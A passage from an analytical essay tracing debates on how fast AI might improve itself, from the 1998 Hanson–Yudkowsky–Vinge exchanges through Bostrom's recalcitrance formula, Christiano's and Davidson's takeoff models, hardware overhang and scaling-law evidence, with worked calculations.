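Moravec called his first assumption, that computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge, "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. His equations still reached infinity when speed rose exponentially with the square root of knowledge, and even when it rose only as the square of knowledge. When speed rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

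He found the cases in between hard to solve unless he left out people's own contribution. Without that contribution, any power of W above one produces an infinity in finite time, but a power close to one delays the infinity. It takes ten times as long to arrive with W raised to the power 1.1 as with W squared.

This makes the runaway look robust, but Moravec had weakened only the step from knowledge to speed. He kept the assumption that a computer twice as fast adds knowledge twice as fast, no matter how much is already known, and that is the step Hanson doubted. Suppose each new piece of knowledge takes more computation to find than the last, and the amount rises as exp(W). Then

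dW/dt = V / exp(W) = 1,

and the machines, for all their growing speed, add knowledge no faster than people did under Moore's law. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had suggested a different remedy in his comment. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make every singularity non-singular, and that some resistance is always present, such as glitches, power failures and the anger of people left behind. His mathematics needs a qualification. Resistance proportional to C changes the equation to

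dC/dt = kC² − rC,

and C still becomes infinite if it starts above r/k. A term that grows as C³ does prevent the infinity, and C levels off at k/r. The obstacles must therefore grow faster than the runaway process itself. Envy and power cuts might do that, but Benford gave no reason to think so.

### More researchers, same doubling time

During the list debate, Hanson called Yudkowsky's scenario the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The scenario assumes that the doubling time of computers shrinks as the total amount of thinking grows, so population growth should shorten it too. But in the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930, while the doubling time had not fallen to a third. For most of history, the population grew while computing hardware did not improve at all.

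Perhaps only the thinking of hardware researchers affects how fast hardware improves. Hanson believed that hardware doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of these researchers either, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling, or that large numbers of computer researchers could have achieved much in 1700.

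Adding people, however, creates problems that making the existing people faster does not. A larger team has more colleagues to coordinate, as Fred Brooks had explained, and some members have to wait for others to finish. Hanson's evidence therefore probably understates what faster minds would achieve, but it is still strong evidence that the pace of improvement does not rise in simple proportion to the amount of thinking.

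Damien Sullivan disputed Yudkowsky's claim that "constant, unenhanced minds" were responsible for Moore's law so far. He thought paper and computers had been enhancing chip designers for years. In the next step, computers would supply the ideas as well, but he saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

Sullivan was right that feedback alone does not settle the matter. Compound interest is a form of feedback, and it makes money grow exponentially without ever becoming infinite. An explosion needs the growth rate to keep rising. But the history of chip design may not show what happens once people no longer do any of the work. Suppose that computers do half the work of a two-year doubling and people do the rest. Even infinitely fast computers would then only cut the time to one year. If computers also take over the people's half, that limit disappears. Whichever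 side is right about what happens afterwards, both should expect decades of steady doubling while people remain the slowest part of the process.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument for it, and agreed that it was not a plausible forecast. He still called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and improvements in the quality of thought, and presented it as the least one should expect. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that it might be greatly optimistic in other respects, so Yudkowsky had to defend it before anyone could accept it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because leaving out some things that would speed up progress does not make a model cautious if it also leaves out the growing difficulty of the work.

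Yudkowsky declined to supply anything more exact. In an answer under the same title, Yudkowsky (1998) said that equations of the kind economists use had never predicted the course of the human race, and that he would not express his "rough models" in mathematics they did not justify. He referred Hanson to his longer web page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". Yet a week earlier he had complained that Vinge's idea was too abstract to debate until somebody gave it a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. Hanson (1998) quoted that message in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*.

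His views later moved closer to his critics'. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (about 2008), he wrote that it would be "way off base" to expect progress to fall back to roughly its 1998 level if Intel's engineers had to work on 1998 computers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he made the returns from reinvested thinking the key issue, which is close to what Hanson had asked him about in 1996. He also wrote that nobody had yet formally modelled smarter agents producing even smarter ones.

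### Max More's surge

Max More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superhuman intelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He doubted even more that, if it did, it would transform the world within days or weeks.

He granted that weak superhumanity would come easily, but argued that a very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination and get lost in long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring impressively fast improvements but no sudden break. He saw no reason why they should be much better at inventing a higher kind of intelligence than human scientists, who already had human-level intelligence and had made no great progress. Inventing one might take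 them years, decades or even centuries.

The comparison with human scientists is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can copy a program, change one part and run both versions through the same test, which nobody can do with a brain. More also argued that a community of people can match one fast mind by dividing up the work. This is true only of work that divides well, which excludes a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

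His point about experiments is much better. If researchers spend a tenth of a project waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would let them finish it only ten times sooner. They could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, running many at once or replacing some with simulations, but they could not eliminate it in a field such as medicine, where a trial must last long enough for patients to get better or worse.

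Max More thought the effects on the world would be slower still, and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless advanced robots or nanotechnology arrived first, it would also have to wait for somebody to build the things it designed. He gave the example of office computers, which were in use for decades before productivity visibly improved, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them. He thought the idea that superintelligence would throw away all the rules overnight came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist.

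Sandberg's comment gives another reason why a single machine might not race ahead. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists from more fields, so a group must be above some minimum size to keep technology advancing by itself. He guessed that this minimum lies between a small nation and the whole world economy. This is a serious obstacle for one machine, but less so for a program whose owners can make a million copies and train them in a million specialities.

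Vinge answered More's argument about speed only by referring him to the analogy with evolution, adding that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. More's reasons are strongest for changes that need factories, customers or permission, and weaker for mathematics or software, where a fast mind can do nearly all the work inside a computer. More also never said how large a surge he expected. Vinge called a transition lasting decades a soft takeoff, so the two men's forecasts overlap more than they seem to.

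### One jump or faster growth

Hanson made an economic argument. If machines suddenly think faster, he wrote, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once, but it need not grow any faster afterwards. For example, suppose faster thinking raises output by a tenth in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year. Ten years later, the economy is still a tenth larger than it would have been, and it is still growing by 3 per cent a year.

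Experience with office computers is consistent with this. American productivity grew unusually fast for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. But research also produces better ways of doing research, and if machines keep getting faster, the economy gets a series of jumps, which amounts to continuing growth. In some economists' models from the 1990s, a larger research effort raises the growth rate permanently, while in others ideas become harder to find and the effect wears off.

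A week after the debate closed, Hanson clarified that he had never said the Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not explained clearly what it was or argued for it coherently. He then gave what he considered the strongest argument for something like it. The world economy's doubling time had fallen in several fairly distinct steps over history, and if the pattern continued, it might fall to two years within the next few decades. He gave this "substantial credence", though he had no proper theory of why it should happen.

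His best guess at the reason was that growth is limited by how fast the number of workers can increase. If AI systems or copies of human minds could do the work, their owners could make as many as they needed. Growth would then depend on how quickly the workers became more productive, which might mean how quickly computer hardware improved. He was far from certain about the date. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from that June, Hanson (1998) had used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put a change to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away.

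Hanson told Finney he was not sure that an economy doubling every two years would be growing fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario. Such an economy would become 32 times as large in a decade, more than the world economy grew in the whole twentieth century.

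## How the positions returned in later debates on the speed of AI progress

Several people from the 1998 discussion kept arguing about the same questions for decades. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated runaway AI progress again in 2008, Sandberg co-wrote a paper on what happens if the software for AI arrives later than the hardware, and Bostrom wrote a book about superintelligence. The link between these later arguments and the 1990s dispute is documented. Other writers reached similar conclusions with no documented link to it, and some arguments that look similar address different questions.

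### A few large insights or many small ones

In the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson had argued that AI would depend on many small insights rather than the few large ones Yudkowsky expected. John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but machines found them astronomically faster. He also argued that people can pass on what they learn but not a better brain, whereas an AI could pass on both. Hanson agreed that this would speed up progress, other things being equal, but asked by how much. Mitchell Porter said he had settled several such questions by flipping a coin, and that a big win was waiting for the first human-level AI.

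Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again on a shared blog in late 2008. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

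Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

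The 1998 debate had mostly been about how fast the world would progress. In 2008 the two men also argued about whether one small team could outpace everyone else. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. This lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and smaller when information leaks to rivals. The size of the insights therefore affects who wins as well as how fast progress is, because one team can find a single large insight and keep it secret but is unlikely to find most of ten thousand small ones by itself.

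Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse speeds up editing a document but doesn't change the inventor's brain, which does the hard part. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant and did not see why AI systems would accumulate advantages faster than people with good tools.

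Yudkowsky's answer makes Engelbart's case a much weaker guide to AI, because an AI that improves its own design can change the part that Engelbart could not. It does not answer Hanson's point about the number of insights, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a way to count. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky described wearing himself out on a walk by asking why he believed what he did about large insights and unavoidable detail.

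Hanson has continued to reject the scenario in which a small team with resources that are tiny by world standards discovers a big innovation in software architecture and then grows very rapidly, as he described it in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In a conversation summarised in notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he compared intelligence to an economy. Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry but not over every other firm in the world, and Hanson expected an insight about one part of intelligence to be similarly limited. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the account he had defended against Hanson, though he still expected runaway progress somewhere above the level of the best human minds.

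### The complexity brake

The best-known objection of the following years came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They named Vinge and Kurzweil as their opponents. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), had argued that technological change has been at least exponential since technology began, because each stage produces better methods for creating the next. An extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) gives his forecast that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The number is easy to reconstruct. If the rate doubles every decade and each decade counts at the rate it ends with, the century contains

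20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years of progress.

Allen and Greaves (2011) argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster computers were not enough, because nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They thought that reaching this understanding by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, would take a massive acceleration in brain research. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage that contrasts the brain, whose structures evolved for particular jobs, with a computer and its billions of identical transistors. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports a comparison that explains why even a complete map of the brain would not be enough.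 Simulating a bird's flight requires knowing how the bird's parts work together as well as its anatomy.

Vinge's stalled future and the complexity brake are different obstacles. Vinge worried that engineers could not make very large systems work, while Allen and Greaves worried that scientists would not understand one particular system soon enough. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

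Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil had written that book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), to answer older objections, including that the brain is too complicated and that software is "stuck in the mud". His main argument was that the genome holds little information. He estimated that it contains about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, and that roughly half of this, 25 million bytes, concerns the brain. On this estimate, the brain's initial design is much smaller than the source code of a large operating system and cannot contain a separate plan for each of the brain's trillions of connections.

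The argument works well against the idea that every circuit has its own design, but it proves little about how hard the design is to discover, since even a short description can take a very long time to find. The biologist PZ Myers had objected a year earlier that a genome is not a blueprint, because its effect depends on how proteins and cells interact while an embryo grows.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's case into three possible sources of the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. It notes that he gave no comparable measures of progress for any of them, so even if progress is slow, readers cannot tell whether it will be too slow for 2045. His case has turned out to be weakest on the third source. Developers have trained networks to converse and write programs without a deep theory of human cognition, so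 slow progress in neuroscience need not slow AI by the same amount. *The Singularity Is Near* also has a problem with evidence. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking, since many technologies have not followed his law.

### Computers that are waiting for a program

Vinge had expected the software for a human-level machine to arrive after the hardware, and to run on computers with power to spare. Later writers call this surplus a "hardware overhang". Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, and Anders Sandberg developed the argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), citing Vinge's 1993 essay. Their paper shows why people who prefer a gradual transition should worry if the sceptics about software are right, since the longer the program takes to arrive, the more cheap computers there will be to run it.

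In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added a "content overhang", the large amount of written knowledge already on the internet. A new AI that could read as well as a person might absorb it quickly. This reverses Lenat's plan for Cyc, in which staff had to type in facts because the program could not yet read.

The usual way of building AI has since weakened the overhang argument. Vinge imagined researchers finding a program that ran easily on machines they already owned. Developers of large neural networks instead spend as much on training as they can afford, so they are likely to reach a given ability with little of the available hardware left idle. They also train the networks on the content, so it is not left unused either.

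Training does create another surplus. A common approximation is that a language model needs six operations per adjustable number to learn from one token (a word or part of a word) and two to read or produce one. In the time it took to train a model, the same computers could therefore process three times as many tokens as it learned from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on some 16,000 chips that each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or roughly 69 days of computing. The number of copies that the same chips could run at ten tokens a second each is

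3 × 15.6 trillion / (69 days × 86,400 seconds × 10) = about 790,000.

Producing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real number could easily be ten times smaller. Even then, a company whose model had just become able to do a researcher's job would own enough chips to run tens of thousands of AI researchers at once. In the 1990s version, the surplus of hardware existed because nobody had found the program, whereas this one exists because training takes so much computing power. It would exist even if progress in design were perfectly smooth.

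The argument has also entered the debate over policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that developing AI sooner could make takeoff slower, because less spare computing power would have built up. Opponents of a pause in AI training similarly argue that chips would accumulate during the pause. But that assumes people would keep buying and improving them. Vinge suggested in 2007 that if nobody can use more powerful hardware, demand falls and manufacturers slow down. A long pause that removed the main reason to buy AI chips might therefore leave a much smaller overhang than one would expect from simple extrapolation.

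### Optimisation power divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom had commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, and in *Superintelligence* he gave the runaway a formula. If I is a system's intelligence,

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of competent design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the system improves faster as it becomes more intelligent, unless recalcitrance rises to match.

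Suppose the effort is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, the result is Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law. If recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence, it cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made an argument in 2014 that the formula helps to check. In a passage quoted by Gwern, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with its square. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. His figure is the square root of 2, about 1.41, divided by 2. But that calculation assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can manage only a design of level 1, although in his example the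 team has just built one of level 2. If it did so in a given time, an AI with twice the ability could build one of level

√(2 × 2²) = 2.83

in the same time, which is 41 per cent better than itself. Later generations would reach 3.36 and 3.67 and never pass 4, as long as each starts from nothing and has the same time to work. If each instead builds on the last design, the total work needed to reach level I is proportional to I², so the extra work for each further step is proportional to I. That is the case in which progress neither speeds up nor slows down. So Naam's assumption does rule out an explosion, but it doesn't imply that a machine must design something weaker than itself.

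Bostrom thought recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might well be low around the human level. A project could buy more computers, give the system more text, or remove inefficiencies its designers had not had time to fix. A single missing component might also have been holding back an otherwise ready system. He distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries from a moderate one lasting months or years and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. He considered a slow takeoff improbable. His categories resemble the hard and soft takeoffs Vinge wrote about in 1998, with a middle category added.

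Bostrom's formula separates the amount of effort from the difficulty of the task, which Vinge and his critics had often discussed together. However, recalcitrance, his term for difficulty, is just effort divided by progress, so the equation can describe any history, including one with little progress. The forecast therefore depends on Bostrom's examples of easy improvements.

Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky's scenario was that it didn't explain why one project should improve so much faster than the rest of the world, and in 2014 he objected that Bostrom had hardly addressed this. Treating intelligence as a single quantity makes the scenario look simpler than it may be. If intelligence consists of thousands of separate abilities, each has its own recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, and success with one may do little to make the others easier to improve.

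### Growth that anyone could see coming

Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued for a slow takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined it in measurable terms, as a takeoff in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than any in economic history, and it would be faster than much of what Vinge would have called a soft takeoff.

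His central argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. If many well-funded groups are competing to automate valuable work, they will use whatever AI exists, even if it is expensive and unreliable. The same goes for self-improvement. Before an AI is excellent at AI research, a mediocre one should already have sped up that research somewhat. By the time a machine could do the whole job, the world would have changed a great deal.

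Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff leads to the same picture of the future as Max More's "surge", but More argued mainly from the obstacles a superintelligence would face. Christiano thought a slow takeoff implied that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner, because people would already be using the imperfect predecessors of superintelligence.

Supporters of a fast takeoff often point out that chimpanzees and people have brains that are fairly similar in structure, but very different achievements. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so this ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI companies, he argued, do select for usefulness, so they would have pursued the easy gains earlier. This argument is persuasive if the companies know what to aim for, but weaker if some important ability is nearly worthless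 until it is almost complete, just as an aeroplane is nearly useless with three quarters of the lift it needs to take off.

Yudkowsky debated Christiano in late 2021. He argued that AI might have little effect on the economy before it became dangerous, since regulations and slow-moving firms would keep imperfect systems out of most industries. If so, world output could fail Christiano's test even if the technology improved smoothly. The two found one prediction on which they differed, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it concerns the pace of progress in mathematics more than whether that progress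 came in a jump.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long a takeoff would last in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured it from when AI could readily perform 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to when it could perform all of them. The length depends on how much more training AI needs to reach the end point than the starting point, and on how fast developers can provide it.

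Davidson's unit was effective computing power:

effective computing power = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of methods.

Halving the number of operations a method needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Suppose each of the three factors doubles every year, so effective computing power grows eightfold. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much computing power as 20 per cent automation, getting from one to the other takes 4.4 years. If partly automated research instead makes operations per dollar and efficiency each grow fourfold a year, the total grows 32-fold a year and the same step takes 2.7 years. In Davidson's model this feedback builds up gradually as AI takes over more tasks, although the tasks it cannot yet do slow overall progress. He gave about even odds to a takeoff of less than three years and roughly a one in four chance to one of less than a year.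 He expected superintelligence to follow full automation, probably within a year.

Davidson's initial best guess was that full automation would require around 10³⁶ operations of training with the methods of 2020. That guess drew on a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith had reviewed Moravec's calculation from the retina, among others. Yudkowsky pointed out the link between Moravec and Cotra in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with an imaginary Moravec in 1988 predicting strong AI for about 2010. He argued that the brain and an AI use their operations so differently that one figure is almost useless for estimating the other.

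His criticism of the dates is fair. Cotra's methods give answers spread over many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, multiplied by the billion or so seconds a person takes to grow up, comes to 10²⁴ operations, while Cotra's estimate for repeating the whole of evolution was about 10⁴¹. The length of Davidson's takeoff depends less on the total computation needed than on the ratio between the amounts needed for the two levels of automation, but nobody had a good way to measure that ratio either.

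Davidson's model also treats hardware and design as interchangeable, which would have struck most people in the 1990s as odd. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas that no amount of computing could replace. In the model, better ideas arrive steadily and multiply the effect of the hardware. This reasonably describes improvements that let an existing method use less computing, but it cannot represent a task that the method would fail however much computing it had.

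### From one brain to a building full of computers

| 1990s position | Later form | What changed | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's many small insights against Yudkowsky's few large ones | Their debate of 2008 | They also asked whether one team could outrun the world | The same two people |
| Vinge's fear that very large systems would defeat engineers | Complexity brake | The obstacle became scientific understanding of the brain | Allen and Greaves opposed Vinge's forecast; the brake only resembles his stalled future |
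| Vinge's lagging software | Hardware overhang | The surplus can come from training as well as from a late discovery | Shulman and Sandberg cited Vinge |
| Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law | Bostrom's formula | Difficulty became a separate quantity | Bostrom took part in the 1998 discussion |
| More's surge | Christiano's slow takeoff | A test based on world output, and an argument from earlier, weaker systems | Resemblance |
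| Moravec's hardware parity | Davidson's model | Total training replaced operating speed | Through Carlsmith and Cotra |

The change in the last row affects all the other rows. When Moravec and Vinge asked whether computers were powerful enough, they mostly compared the speed of one machine with the speed of one brain. Later authors ask how many operations developers can afford in total for training, and a thousand cheap computers running for one year supply as many as one such computer running for a thousand years. Moravec came closest to this when he allowed for much larger computers to train his robots' programs. Matching the brain's speed therefore settles much less than it seemed to in 1993, because a machine might easily run a human-level program that nobody could yet afford to train.

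Running many copies of a model also changes what "faster than a person" means. Vinge's weak superhumanity was one mind thinking at high speed. A company with 100,000 copies has something more like a large research institute. It faces the coordination problem Fred Brooks described, and the copies may all make the same mistakes.

The delays that Doug Jones and Max More described came from factories and laboratories. Many experiments in AI research are now training runs, which are limited by the supply of chips. A laboratory that uses most of its chips to run artificial researchers has fewer left to test their proposals.

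## What thirty years of AI show about computing power and design

In the first half of 2005, the world's fastest computer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain. Vinge's window for the Singularity opened the same year, but no human-level machine appeared. The fastest computers have since become about ten thousand times faster, and AI has improved enormously. People who thought AI lacked computing power and people who thought it lacked the right design can both cite this record as support, because power and design usually improved together. The most useful results are those in which one changed and the other stayed the same.

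### When computers passed the estimates for the brain

IBM's BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 136.8 trillion FLOP per second in June 2005, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). By November IBM had doubled the machine's size again, and TOP500 reported that no other computer had ever passed 100 trillion. The date when hardware matched the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts, but estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second give dates within sixteen years of each other.

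| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer above it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner | 2008 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | Summit | 2018 |
| Workshop pessimists, 1992 | 2 × 10²⁰ | None by 2026 | – |

*Speeds are for solving systems of linear equations.*

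Some people in those years thought that computers were still far from matching the brain's processing power. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*, written while IBM was designing Roadrunner, puts a $30 million Blue Gene at slightly over 10¹⁴ operations a second. It puts the brain at up to 10¹⁷ by counting signals at synapses, the method Merkle and Bostrom had used.

By one way of counting, a single chip reached Moravec's figure in 2017. NVIDIA called its V100 the first graphics processor to pass 100 trillion operations a second in deep learning, and put its peak at 125 trillion. These are low-precision operations, which are good enough for most neural networks. TOP500 counts 64-bit operations, and the V100 can do only 7.5 trillion of those a second, according to Feldman (2017) in *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*.

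Moravec focused mainly on $1,000 computers, which he expected to match the brain in the 2020s. In low-precision arithmetic, this forecast came true in 2020, when the RTX 3080, a graphics card with a theoretical peak of 119 trillion operations a second, went on sale for $699.

BlueGene/L is weak evidence about AI because its owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons, not to build a mind. The V100 is a better test, since AI laboratories bought it by the thousand. OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but usually failed to multiply two-digit numbers. Matching the brain's speed is therefore not enough to match its abilities.

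Neither Vinge nor Moravec had claimed that it was. Vinge expected the software to arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. In his 2003 notes, he added that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might have the raw hardware but be unable to organise its parts.

Whether parity is necessary is harder to judge. Nobody built a human-level machine before 2005, but nobody built an undisputed one in the two decades after 2005 either. Language models also do some kinds of thinking with surprisingly little computing power. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion adjustable numbers for each token. At two operations per number, producing ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, takes

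2 × 37 billion × 10 = 7.4 × 10¹¹ operations a second.

That is less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure, yet the model can explain a theorem or write a working program. Moravec might not have been very surprised, because he thought that reasoning needs far less computing power than seeing and moving do. The case for needing powerful hardware is now strongest for training, which takes vastly more computation than running the model.

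### Chess and photographs

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 does not show how much computing power and design each contributed, because IBM improved both. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996. Before the rematch, the engineers roughly doubled the machine's speed, built chips that recognised more features of a position, and had a grandmaster help them adjust how it evaluated positions. Moravec (1998) also pointed out in *Robot* that the machine's power was specialised. Its chips processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would, but it had only about 1,000 MIPS for general purposes.

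Later programs are more informative because they played about as well with less computing power. Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov in 2003 on a computer that could perform at most about 15 billion instructions a second, a 200th of the equivalent figure for Deep Blue. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at grandmaster level on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. McCarthy was therefore right that a better-designed program could play as well with far less computation. However, programmers found these designs through decades of experiments on faster and faster machines, as Moravec had expected.

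In the 2012 image-recognition contest, every team had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The winning network, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the right answer among its five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, while the runner-up failed for 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's basic design resembled the one LeCun's group had used to read postal codes in 1989. But it had 60 million adjustable numbers where LeCun's had about 10,000, and its designers trained it for nearly a week on two graphics cards made for video games. They also improved the method in several ways. The combination worked, but the contest didn't measure how much each change contributed.

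Karpathy ran a cleaner test ten years later, described in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He rebuilt LeCun's network and trained it on similar data, then added modern methods without enlarging the network or the dataset. This removed about 60 per cent of the errors, although the improved version also trained for longer. Better methods would thus have helped a great deal in 1989, but only with reading handwritten digits, because the data contained nothing else.

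### Sutton's lesson and the scaling laws

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from reward, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, win in the long run. He drew this conclusion from work on chess, Go, speech and vision, where researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but they eventually lost to people who relied on much more computation.

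Sutton's essay supports Moravec against Lenat, who had wanted people to write down what a machine needs to know. It is also an argument about design, because Sutton recommended the kinds of programs that keep improving as computers get faster, and most do not. His examples come from history rather than controlled experiments, so computing power, data and methods all changed at once. Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying knowledge. Networks like AlexNet work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture.

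The scaling laws supplied the missing experiments. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), kept the basic design and the source of the text the same. They varied the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power, and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. When size and text were not the limit, the loss followed

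loss ∝ (training computation)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. The trends extend over six orders of magnitude, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Changing the network's proportions, such as making it deeper and narrower, made little difference within wide limits. These results are the best evidence that more computing power alone improves a suitable design, though a lower loss does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

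Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did nearly the opposite in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They kept the amount of computation the same and varied how they divided it between a larger network and more text. Kaplan's results had favoured large networks, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann's group trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text. At six operations per number and token, the two models took

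- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10²³ operations;
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Chinchilla was trained with almost the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a better design decision made it a clearly better model. It answered about 68 per cent of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

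These results also make it possible to estimate what a modern design could have done with the computers of 1993. At its measured speed, the CM-5 at Los Alamos would have performed this much work in a year:

59.7 billion × 31.5 million seconds = 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

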